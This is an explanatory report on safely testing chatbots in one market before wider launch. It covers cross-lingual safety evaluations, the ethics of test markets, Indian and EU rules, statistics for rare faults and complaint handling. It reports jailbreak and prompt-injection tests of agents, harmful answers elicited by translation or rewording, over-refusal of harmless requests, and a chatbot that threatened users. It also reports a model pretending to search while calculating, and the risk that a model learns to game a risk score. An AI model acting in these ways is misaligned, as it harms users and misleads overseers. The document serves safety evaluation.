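*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers a possible explanation. The researchers gave models harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili and examined the models' internal activity. For most pairs of model and language, less than 10% of the signal associated with refusing in English remained. The models seemed to represent what the prompts meant without connecting that meaning to a refusal, so a chatbot can understand a language reasonably well and still fail to refuse harmful requests in it.

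An international network of AI safety institutes, which are mostly government bodies that test AI models, has also studied the problem in three published joint exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first, a pilot, in November 2024, and the other two followed in February and July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no later published exercise.

The February exercise tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. On average, people judged 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's to be acceptable. Vij and colleagues found that results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of those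 in English. The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of these prompts.

English did not always score highest. On privacy, it scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and about 14% below for the other. The exercise used one run per language for most results and had few annotators, so small differences between languages mean little.

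In July the institutes tested agents, meaning models that use tools to carry out tasks. The part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information used 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including Hindi and Telugu. Some tasks were openly harmful, while others were harmless but led the agent to a file or web page containing malicious instructions. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for the larger model and 23% for the smaller. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but only because of the larger model.

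These pass rates measure competence as well as safety, so they are not as alarming as they look. An agent could also fail a harmless task because it refused or couldn't use the tools, which translation errors sometimes broke.

Both exercises also checked whether an AI model could replace human graders. In February, the AI grader disagreed with people on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In July, disagreement ranged from 15% to 41% and was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A company planning a test in India should therefore have people who read Hindi and Telugu check a sample of the conversations. Neither India nor Indonesia took part in either exercise, and neither exercise covered Indonesian, although Malay is closely related to it.

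A more recent study covers newer models and many more languages. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, started with 200 harmful requests in English. AI models often refuse to translate such text, so the researchers first replaced the harmful words with blanks. They then had a model translate the rest and fill the blanks in the new language. They did this for 60 languages, and made matching harmless requests by filling the blanks with innocent words. Another AI model judged the answers:

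| Model | Unsafe answers in English | Unsafe answers after translation | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |

In an English test, Olmo would have looked perfectly safe and Llama the worst of the six models, but after translation Llama did much better than Olmo. GPT-OSS remained safe in other languages, but it also refused nearly a third of harmless requests. This figure may be too high, since human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. On a second set of 500 requests in 44 languages, translation made four of the models between 2.4 and 4.4 times as likely to give unsafe answers.

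Neuwinger and colleagues also wrote versions that mentioned local groups, events and institutions. These did not raise the average rate of unsafe answers for most models, but they exposed some failures that translation alone had missed. A company can't generate every local reference automatically, so it still needs people who know the country.

A smaller experiment in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) shows that a clean English result can mislead. Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 prompts in English, but it gave 35 unsafe answers out of 375 when the same prompts were in five other languages, including Bengali, Tagalog and Yoruba. The exact rate is uncertain because a small AI classifier labelled the answers and no Yoruba speaker had checked those in Yoruba.

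Safety tests for a test market should cover every language people will use, including mixtures such as Hindi with English words. A company can reasonably start by limiting the test market to English speakers, but it then needs another first stage for each language it adds.

### Whether the test is fair to the people in it

Companies often release products gradually. A supermarket can try a new sandwich in one city without asking customers to sign a consent form. A gradual release can also expose far fewer people to a fault. If a chatbot seriously upsets one user in 10,000, a test with a million people harms about 100 of them, while a launch to 100 million harms about 10,000. The test market may also benefit, as Indian users did when they got ChatGPT Go before anyone else. The Decoder defended Bing's rapid rollout more broadly, arguing that large AI models may only achieve their potential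 for society if companies develop them together with society.

The objection is that people in the test market never agreed to help. If the company doesn't announce the test, they can't weigh the risk or avoid it, and they may not realise that strange behaviour is worth reporting. They may also have less redress than customers in the company's home country, because the company may have few support staff who speak their language and suing a foreign company can be slow and expensive. The Decoder pointed out that Microsoft's own principles called for a well-prepared society and clear guidelines, neither of which existed when it launched Bing Chat.

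The argument from numbers holds only if the company learns from the 100 people it harms. If it ignores their complaints and launches anyway, the test protects nobody and only exposes people in the test market to the fault for longer. This is roughly what happened with the hostile replies in Microsoft's test in India.

The risk of a one-country test also has to be compared with what the company would otherwise have done. The test is clearly safer than launching the same product everywhere next week. But the company might instead have spent another month on paid testers, as Microsoft could have done before launching Bing Chat. Paid testers would have known what they were taking part in, and the company would have had a much better chance of hearing about problems. A company should use paid testers first and involve the public only to learn what paid testers can't show.

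The argument from numbers also doesn't explain why the users should all live in one country. A random 1% of users worldwide would spread the risk more evenly. A company has a good reason to concentrate the test if it needs to check a local language or comply with local law, but a weaker one if it chose the country because testing there is cheap or draws little attention. The test is also more unfair if the same country keeps going first, as India did during Microsoft's two years of tests.

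It is hard to defend an unannounced public test of a model that the company knows is unfinished, because announcing the test has little downside. People may behave differently when they know about a test, and some would probably try to break the chatbot. This is mostly an advantage for a company looking for faults, and Microsoft's simulated users had been too polite.

### How far the comparison with clinical trials goes

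Medical researchers face a similar problem when they test a drug in one country and expect to sell it mostly in others. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, adopted in 1964 and last revised in 2024, sets ethical principles for such research. Researchers must tell participants about the study's aims, methods, possible benefits and risks, and about their right to refuse or withdraw. An independent ethics committee must approve the study before it starts. Research on people in particularly vulnerable situations is justified only if it responds to their own health needs and priorities and they stand to benefit from the results.

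A public test of a chatbot resembles a drug trial in some ways. The company runs it partly to learn, knows more about the risks than the users do, and may use the results mainly to benefit people elsewhere. But a drug can do irreversible damage, and a seriously ill patient may have few alternatives to joining a trial. A person insulted by a search chatbot can usually close the window and use ordinary search. A country is also not a vulnerable group just because its people are poorer than the company's usual customers. And if companies needed trial-style consent for every software change, people would soon click through the forms without reading them.

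The comparison is stronger for chatbots that could do lasting harm to users who can't easily judge their answers, such as one that advises people about medicines or one that lonely teenagers use at night. A first public test of such a product should have independent review and explicit consent. For an ordinary search assistant, clear notice and an easy way to opt out seem sufficient.

The principle about benefits is useful in either case. If a company tests a chatbot in Indonesia, it should plan to offer the finished product there, in Indonesian and at a price people can afford. ChatGPT Go meets this standard because OpenAI designed its price and payment methods for Indian customers. A company would fail it by testing an English chatbot in India solely to improve a product for Americans.

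### Rules in India and the European Union

On 1 March 2024, a year after Bing Chat's launch, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology advised technology companies to seek government permission before releasing AI models that were unreliable or still in testing. It also told them to warn users about inaccurate output and to report to the ministry within 15 days. According to *India Warns Devs — No Unreliable AI*, the advisory was not binding, and its scope was unclear. One minister said it applied only to "significant" platforms, without defining the term, and not to startups. Another said it was aimed at AI for social media. The advisory might therefore have covered a test like Microsoft's, but a company could have argued that a search engine was outside its scope.

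The article objected that requiring permission would hold back valuable innovation, and noted that nobody had explained how to certify a model as reliable. The second point is more serious for a test market, since a company often runs the test because it doesn't yet know how reliable the model is.

The ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March. The new version no longer asked companies to get permission. Instead, it asked them to label the output of under-tested models as possibly unreliable, and suggested a "consent popup" to tell users. These measures address the problem of unannounced tests more directly and would be much easier for companies to follow. But the new version was still an advisory, so it is better evidence of what the government expected in 2024 than of any right users could enforce.

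The European Union has more detailed rules on testing, but for a narrower set of products. Article 60 of its AI Act covers real-world tests of high-risk AI systems before they reach the market, such as hiring systems, where a faulty decision could do serious harm. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60* sets out the conditions. The company must submit a testing plan to a national regulator. If the regulator doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan is approved, unless national law requires an explicit answer. The test can last six months and be extended once for another six. Participants can withdraw at any time and have their personal data deleted, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. If a serious incident occurs, the company must report it and either fix the problem immediately or suspend the test. It is also liable for damage under the ordinary EU and national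 rules.

If another organisation uses the system in the test, it must sign an agreement with the organisation running the test on their responsibilities. Such an agreement would be useful for any partner release.

Article 61 requires informed consent before the test begins. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61* lists what the company must tell participants, including the purpose of the test, any likely inconvenience, how long they will take part, how to reverse a decision and whom to contact. The company must record each person's consent and give them a copy. Law enforcement is exempt from asking for consent where doing so would make the test impossible.

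In the summer of 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* widened these rules by extending Article 60 to high-risk systems in more kinds of regulated product. It also added Article 60a, which lets member states permit tests of AI in a further group of products, including vehicles and aircraft. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*, the new testing provisions began to apply on 2 August.

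Most chatbots fall outside Articles 60 and 61 because they are not high-risk systems. A chatbot that answers general questions in a search engine would usually not be high-risk, even if it insulted users, but one offered for screening job applicants probably would be. The Act generally exempts testing before a product reaches the market, but Article 2, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, excludes testing in real-world conditions from this exemption. An ordinary chatbot tested on the public therefore has neither the exemption nor a testing procedure of its own, unless the test takes place in a regulatory sandbox, a programme supervised by a regulator.

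A company could launch the chatbot in one EU country and call it a beta. Data protection law would then apply, and the Act's other duties might too, but Article 61 would not require the company to ask users whether they want to be part of a test.

### What to tell users and what to offer them

Even where the law doesn't require it, Article 61 is a good starting point for a notice. A company could put something like this on the screen before the first message, in each language of the test:

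> This is a test version. We are trying it with some users in India until 31 March, before a wider launch. It can give false answers, and in long conversations it may become rude. Our staff and the company that developed the model may read what you write. You can return to ordinary search, delete your conversations or report a problem at any time.

The notice should list the faults the company already knows about. The warning "AI can make mistakes" applies to every chatbot and gives users no idea that this one might start insulting them. The notice should also name both companies, because a user might trust one with a private conversation but not the other. The partner should update the notice if it replaces the model during the test.

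Users must be able to return to the ordinary product easily, and they should not lose anything when they do. If the chatbot can make bookings or send messages, they also need a way to undo its actions. The company should give them a reporting button inside the chat and support staff who speak their language and know about the test. A user who loses money, for example by paying for a booking the chatbot made by mistake, should be able to claim it back locally without having to work out which company's software was responsible.

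When the test ends, the company should tell users what it found and whether they can keep using the chatbot. If the company launches elsewhere first, it should give them a launch date for their country or tell them there won't be one.

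## How large a test must be to find a rare fault

A test can end without a complaint because the product has no serious fault, or because too few people used it for a fault to turn up. Simple arithmetic helps show how far to trust a clean result. In an invented example, a partner's chatbot threatens the user in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. The partner tests it on 50,000 conversations in one country and expects a million a day after the launch, when the chatbot would threaten about ten people a day.

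### The chance of seeing the fault once

Let p be the chance that any one conversation contains the fault, and n the number of conversations in the test. Each conversation is free of the fault with probability 1 − p. If the conversations are independent, the chance that all of them are free of it is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The chance that the fault appears at least once is therefore:

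1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1 in 100,000 and n at 50,000, the test has about a 39% chance of finding the fault. It will probably miss the fault, although about ten users would run into it on the first day after launch.

A test of n conversations has a 95% chance of at least one occurrence when (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p for small p, n is about 3/p. The partner would need 300,000 conversations, six times as many as it planned.

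Medical researchers size studies in the same way. *Safety and Effectiveness of Motherwort Injection for Hemostasis and Menstrual Regulation*, a study protocol, starts from an earlier finding that 0.079% of patients had an adverse reaction to the drug. About 3,800 participants would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one reaction. The researchers chose 20,000, partly to estimate the rate more precisely and get some idea of who was at risk. A company testing a chatbot has the same reason to run a larger test than it needs to see a fault once, since one threatening conversation is little evidence of what triggers the fault or how common it is.

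### What a clean test rules out

The same equation gives an upper limit on how common a fault could be when a test finds none. If the true rate were above 3/n, a test of n conversations would have less than a 5% chance of finding no fault. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the upper 95% limit on the rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who read about operations with no complications, or who had not yet had a disaster themselves.

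They gave the rule for samples of more than 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact limit, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 30 patients, the exact limit is 9.5%, compared with 10% under the rule. The difference is negligible for thousands of conversations.

If the partner's 50,000 conversations are all clean, the fault could still occur in 1 of every 16,700, or 60 times a day after the launch. Larger tests lower the limit in proportion:

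| Conversations in the test | Chance of containing the invented fault | Upper 95% limit after a clean test | Faults a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 1 in 3,300 | 300 |
| 50,000 | 39% | 1 in 16,700 | 60 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 in 33,300 | 30 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 1 in 333,000 | 3 |

The limit is not a forecast, and the probability that the true rate is below it may not be 95%, because that probability also depends on what the company knew before the test. If the previous version threatened people, a clean test of the new one should reassure the company less. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for including such knowledge in the calculation and warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions.

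Suppose a company compares two versions of a chatbot by the upper limits on how often they threaten people. One version made no threats in 10,000 conversations, so its limit is 1 in 3,300. The other threatened five people in 100,000 conversations, and its limit is about 1 in 9,500. The company would choose the version that it knows threatens people, because it tested that version more.

This is a fair criticism, but prior knowledge is also easy to abuse. A team that feels sure of its model can build that confidence into the calculation and then mistake the result for evidence that it was right. A developer and a partner who have to agree on a launch should probably look at the plain 3/n first and argue about prior knowledge separately.

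### Assumptions behind the arithmetic

The formula treats each conversation as a separate try with the same chance of failure, but one person may have many conversations. Suppose 5,000 users have ten conversations each, and the fault appears only with the 1 person in 100,000 who argues in a way that always provokes a threat. The test then amounts to 5,000 tries rather than 50,000, and its chance of including such a person is only about 5%.

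The product also has to stay the same during the test. If the partner changes the system prompt every week for ten weeks, it has run ten small tests instead of one large one, and only the last week's test covers the final version.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures by multiplying a model's failure rate by the expected number of queries. It describes this as a first approximation, since failures can be correlated and attackers can adapt. The paper also repeats the calculation with three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next adds other failures to refuse, and the broadest adds gibberish. A company can change a model's apparent failure rate a good deal by choosing a different definition.

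Finally, somebody has to notice the fault. If users report only 1 in 100 threats to someone who reads the report, the partner will hear of a threat in about 1 of every 10 million conversations, and would need 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of at least one report. Even if a test of 50,000 conversations produced no reports, there could still be 6,000 threats a day after the launch.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a drug had no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long. Complaints are also a poor basis for estimating how often a fault occurs. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance on drugs advises against using spontaneous reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

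Better detection usually costs less than a larger test. If the partner runs an automatic classifier over every conversation and it catches 80% of threats, the partner needs 375,000 conversations rather than 30 million. If the classifier also flags 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations, staff would have to read about 375 false alarms to find three threats, which would take one person a few days.

### When the users change after the launch

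Now suppose the fault occurs only in long conversations, as Bing's hostility mostly did, and affects 1 in 1,000 of them. Long conversations make up 1% of the test, so the overall rate is still 1 in 100,000. After the launch, people come to rely on the chatbot, and long conversations grow to 10% of its use. The overall rate rises tenfold to 1 in 10,000, or 100 threats a day, although the model has not changed.

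A bigger test with the same kind of users would not have predicted this. With 5 million conversations, the partner would have seen about 50 threats and measured the rate quite accurately at 1 in 100,000. It would then have expected ten threats a day and got 100. More conversations reduce the random error in the measured rate, but they don't make the test's users any more like later users.

It helps to apply the rule of three to each group separately, as drug researchers do for different ages and sexes. The original test of 50,000 contains only 500 long conversations. If all 500 are clean, the fault could still affect as many as 1 in 167 long conversations. With 100,000 long conversations a day after the launch, there could be up to 600 threats a day, ten times the figure for the test as a whole.

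Testing by group can also make the test much smaller. The partner needs 300,000 ordinary conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the fault, but only 3,000 long ones. It could pay testers to hold long conversations, or admit more users who already do. To estimate the overall fault rate, it would then multiply the rate in each group by the share of use it expects from that group, and add up the results.

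But the partner has to think of the right groups. It can easily measure the length of a conversation, but it may not think to separate people who argue with the chatbot from people who don't. Weighting also can't correct for a kind of user who is entirely missing from the test.

Attackers are an important group of this kind. *SCARCE* (2026) models a chatbot's users as mostly harmless, with a small fraction who try to break its rules, and estimates the chance of a violation per turn for a given fraction. That fraction is close to zero in a limited preview, so before a public launch the developer should repeat the calculation for several plausible fractions.

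### Searching for faults on purpose

Testers who deliberately try to make the chatbot threaten them can find in an afternoon a fault that would appear once in 100,000 ordinary conversations, but they can't say how often other users will see it. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated red teaming shifts the test towards prompts that cause failures, so the test no longer reflects how likely those prompts are in ordinary use.

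Their own method keeps track of that probability. It generates prompts at random from a fixed recipe, keeps those that produced the worst answers, makes variations on them, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, for example, three rounds lead to prompts that make up about one thousandth of the original mix. They tried it on ten open-weight models and two frontier models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and could estimate the probability of extremely long answers with as few as 200 evaluations. But the estimate applies to their artificial prompts, and they warn against reading it as a rate in real use.

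Importance sampling can also estimate a fault's rate from a deliberate search. The tester alters a copy of the model so that it misbehaves often, collects its bad answers, and calculates how much less likely the original model is to produce each one. If the altered copy gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and the original is 10,000 times less likely to give it, the original gives it once in 100,000 tries.

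Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used this method on five small open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each 10,000 times. Importance sampling produced similar estimates to plain repetition with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

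The rate of harmful answers depended heavily on how a request was worded. Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes an estimated once in a million tries, but to a harmless-looking rewording of the same question an estimated 19% of the time. A partner that tests only one phrasing of each dangerous request therefore learns rather little, even if it asks thousands of times.

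Angell and colleagues' method needs the model's weights, so under hosted access only the developer could use it. It also relies on an AI judge that makes mistakes, and they tested it only on single questions, whereas a fault like the invented one appears only in a long conversation. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the altered copy rarely fails in one of the ways the original does, the estimate can be badly wrong even when the tester has collected many failures.

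### Replaying past conversations

Before OpenAI replayed old conversations through GPT-5.6, it checked this method's accuracy on earlier models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases and compared the forecasts with what happened after launch.

The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by at least half from one model to the next. The replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, while OpenAI's older tests with difficult prompts predicted it in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the replays were only about as accurate across the 20 kinds of fault as assuming that each fault would stay as common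 as it had been with the previous model.

The worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, where the model uses its browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product. If the simulation had matched the product perfectly, the change in users' conversations would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5.

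That is much smaller than the tenfold change in the invented example. But it comes from successive versions of one established product, and Williams and colleagues caution that it is not evidence about a product with significantly new abilities. A partner launching its first chatbot, or expanding from one country to the whole world, should expect a larger change.

A company without its own chat records can use public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, to forecast how often faults would occur. The forecasts were typically within a factor of about three of the real rates, but the errors were about 37 times larger for faults connected with tools and long tasks than for other faults. About 67% of the conversations had only one or two user messages,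 so a partner worried about long conversations would have to select the long ones.

Sample size limits replays just as it limits live tests. OpenAI says its method can't measure faults rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and that a million replays would probably miss a fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to cause trouble, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling.

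### Extrapolating from the worst results

Even a test that finds no failures contains near misses, and their pattern may indicate how bad the worst case will be in a larger deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a forecasting method based on this idea.

They call the probability that a given query produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability, which can be tiny but not zero. They measure how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. In many of their experiments, the logarithm of the highest probability shrank towards zero by a roughly constant factor each time the number of queries rose tenfold.

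Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Written as a power of ten, the chance has gone from an exponent of −6 to −4, which is a third smaller. If the exponent shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be about −2.7 for the worst of 10,000, or roughly 1 in 470. For the worst of 100,000, the chance will be about 1 in 60. A small test with no failures would then be enough to predict that a larger set will include a query that fails quite regularly.

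Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores in the sample to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed each score, and extend the line to the number of queries in the deployment.

Their main experiment tested requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 queries per substance written by a language model. From samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries, the researchers forecast the highest probability that any one of 10,000 to 90,000 other queries would elicit the instructions. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. About a third of the forecasts were too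 low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

A forecast within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether to investigate further, but that margin is wide for approving a launch. To save time, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, they sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the forecasts were still fairly accurate.

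The method also has limits that matter for a first stage. The largest deployments in the experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the sample, and a popular chatbot may handle far more. A line fitted to ten points depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the sample. The researchers also drew the sample and the deployment from the same source, so they did not test what happens when the users change. They suggest a small beta test could supply representative queries, but this assumes its users resemble later ones.

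Later work supports these doubts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real WildChat messages marked as toxic and forecast the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tried, by a factor of about 60 in one example they picked to show a large error.

Their explanation is much the same as for the long conversations. In another experiment, users tried to extract a password from a model, and 0.32% of the attempts used a specially optimised attack. A sample of 44 attempts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The highest scores in the sample came from ordinary attempts, so the line described only those attempts. No forecaster can predict how a model will respond to a rare kind of input from its responses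 to common ones if the two are unrelated.

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until its worst failures become predictable. In the password experiment, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the model far less likely to reveal the password. They have tried it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters. They acknowledge that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

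Angell and colleagues' estimates, which take less computation, could replace the single harmful sentence that Jones and colleagues relied on. From a random 30% of 7,725 reworded requests, Angell and colleagues reliably predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70%, though a random split again keeps the mix of requests the same. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) studied the related problem of using a small number of attempts to predict what a model will do over a huge number. They found that the standard methods have statistical shortcomings, especially when data are scarce, and proposed using more of the attempts on harder problems.

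For now, a partner could use such a forecast as a reason to test more or delay, but a reassuring forecast is a weak reason to launch.

### A plan fixed in advance

The partner should write its plan before the first conversation and give the developer a copy. OpenAI publicly registered a plan for its GPT-5.4 forecasts. The plan listed the 20 kinds of fault and the statistical tests, and said that OpenAI would measure the results 7 to 21 days after the release.

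The plan also covered faults that nobody had thought of. OpenAI assumed that its audit would catch any new kind of misaligned behaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and allowed for up to ten such kinds. With about 700,000 replies, it could then rule out new kinds more common than 1 in 35,000 replies. For the same sample, the rule of three would have given a limit of about 1 in 230,000, but only if the auditors recognised a new fault the first time they saw it.

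OpenAI did not follow its registered plan exactly. It revised the forecasts after the release, though before anyone on the team had looked at the results, and later corrected two errors, one of which was a copying mistake that had favoured its own method. After the corrections, Williams and colleagues no longer treat the method's advantage over the older tests as confirmed. Readers would have had little way to check any of this if the plan had not been registered.

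For the invented chatbot, a plan might start by defining a threat, with examples, and naming two people to decide doubtful cases. It would then set the sample size from the number of faults the partner could accept after the launch. Say the partner could accept 100 threats a day in long conversations, or one in every 1,000 long conversations. If its classifier and readers catch 80% of threats, it needs to check 3,750 long conversations. If it also checks 50,000 short ones and finds no threats, the estimated upper limit for short conversations would be about 68 threats a day. The partner can check the 80% figure by planting known examples among the conversations.

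If the developer could accept only ten threats a day in long conversations, it would need to test 37,500 long conversations. It might then be cheaper to launch with a cap on conversation length and test longer ones later.

The plan should also name the subgroups, at least by length, language and whether the user is new. Otherwise, a team that sees three threats can usually find an unusual feature the users share and treat the threats as exceptions.

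A stopping rule can set lower limits for more serious faults. *Safety and Tolerability of Lactobacillus reuteri DSM 17938 and Effects on Biomarkers*, a trial of a probiotic in healthy adults, set a separate limit for each adverse event. For 30 people followed for 56 days, the limit was 29 cases of fever but only 3 of sepsis. The researchers reported to a safety board after every ten participants and would have halted the trial for the board to review if any event reached its limit.

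The partner could likewise pause the test after one confirmed threat but tolerate some rudeness. If it accepts rudeness in 1 of 100 long conversations, it should expect to catch about 30 cases among the 3,750. At that rate, the chance of catching 40 or more is below 5%, so it could stop at 40.

After a repair, the count for the new version starts again from zero. The partner should also report every test it ran, because running the original test of 50,000 conversations twice without changing anything would give it an 85% chance of getting at least one clean result to show the developer.

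## Handling complaints and deciding whether to widen, hold or withdraw

A rule that pauses a test after one confirmed threat from the chatbot only works if a report of the threat reaches someone who knows the rule. In a partner release, the report may pass through a support agent and two of the partner's teams before it reaches the developer. Each of them can leave out details, so the developer may receive a report of a threat as a complaint about the chatbot's tone.

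### One complaint, from the user to the developer

Suppose a shopping company in Indonesia is testing a chatbot built on another company's model. A customer argues with it for 40 minutes about a late refund, and it says it will tell her employer that she is a thief. She takes a screenshot and writes to customer support that the chatbot was rude and frightened her.

The customer knows what happened but not which version of the model she was using. Her screenshot shows only the last two of 31 messages, so it leaves out the argument that led to the threat. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting faults in AI. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was. Most of the systems ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. A report button in the chat could attach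 these details and the conversation automatically. The company should first tell the customer who will read the conversation, because she may have typed her bank details into it.

The support agent may see only her message. If he files it under "refunds", or translates it into English as "customer unhappy with tone", the record won't mention the threat. Support agents can't diagnose a model, but they can work from a short list of things to pass on the same day, such as threats, encouragement of self-harm, other people's private data, and purchases nobody asked for. The agent should pass on the customer's own words, even if she is the only person to complain and he has never heard of the product. Such a rule could have helped Microsoft's agent when Gupta complained in November 2022.

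The partner's product team often sees complaints as weekly totals, which count a threat from the chatbot as one more complaint about tone. The team can usually read the conversation itself if the company keeps records and its privacy notice allows this. Before adding "always be polite" to the system prompt and closing the case, the team should save the conversation, the chatbot's exact version and any documents it had retrieved, then replay the conversation many times. If the model makes the threat in one replay out of ten, five replays have a 59% chance of missing it, while 30 have only a 4% chance. A few replays without a threat are therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The team should treat the report as serious if the threat recurs, or if nobody can explain why it happened.

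The partner's safety team needs the full conversation too, though usually without the customer's name, so it can search the records for similar cases and find out which layer causes the fault. It may be unable to identify the layer if the product team has already changed the system prompt without saving the old one. If the model makes the same threat without the partner's system prompt, the safety team should alert the developer immediately, because other partners' customers may also be at risk.

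The developer may not be allowed to read the conversation, even if the model runs in the cloud. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*, as it stood in 2024, promised companies using OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud that OpenAI would not have access to their prompts or the models' replies. Microsoft says its own staff may analyse them for harmful content and misuse, but some customers can apply to change this monitoring. Under such an arrangement, the developer depends on the partner to report the threat.

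The partner can get around part of the privacy problem by rewriting the conversation with an invented customer and order, then checking that it still provokes the threat. Its report to the developer could be quite short:

> We have confirmed that test version 14 of the chatbot threatened to contact a user's employer after 31 messages in Indonesian about a late refund. This happened in Indonesia on 3 March at 21:40 local time. The chatbot repeated the threat in 4 of 30 replays with our system prompt and 3 of 30 without it. We attach a rewritten conversation with no personal details. We have stopped admitting new users. Can you reproduce this by tomorrow?

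The developer should run the attached conversation on the partner's version of the model and on its other current versions. If the other versions also produce the threat, the developer needs to warn every partner that uses them. Somebody should also reply to the customer, who still doesn't know whether the chatbot can contact her employer.

### What each signal tends to miss

Complaints are only one way to learn about a fault, and the others fail in different ways:

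| Signal | What it finds well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Common annoyances, and sudden changes between versions | Rare faults, and faults that users enjoy |
| Complaints | Failures that upset people or cost them money | Errors that users don't notice |
| Automated classifiers | Known kinds of harmful text, in every conversation | Faults that nobody has defined |
| Sampled conversations | Unexpected behaviour that a careful reader can recognise | Almost anything rare |
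| Outside researchers | Faults that take skill or persistence to find | Faults in tests they can't join |

Microsoft runs classifiers for its cloud customers that look for set categories of harm in prompts and replies, mainly to detect customers who misuse the service. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate when a customer has opted out of human review. If a chatbot agrees with a user's plan to stop taking her medicine, such classifiers might not flag anything it writes.

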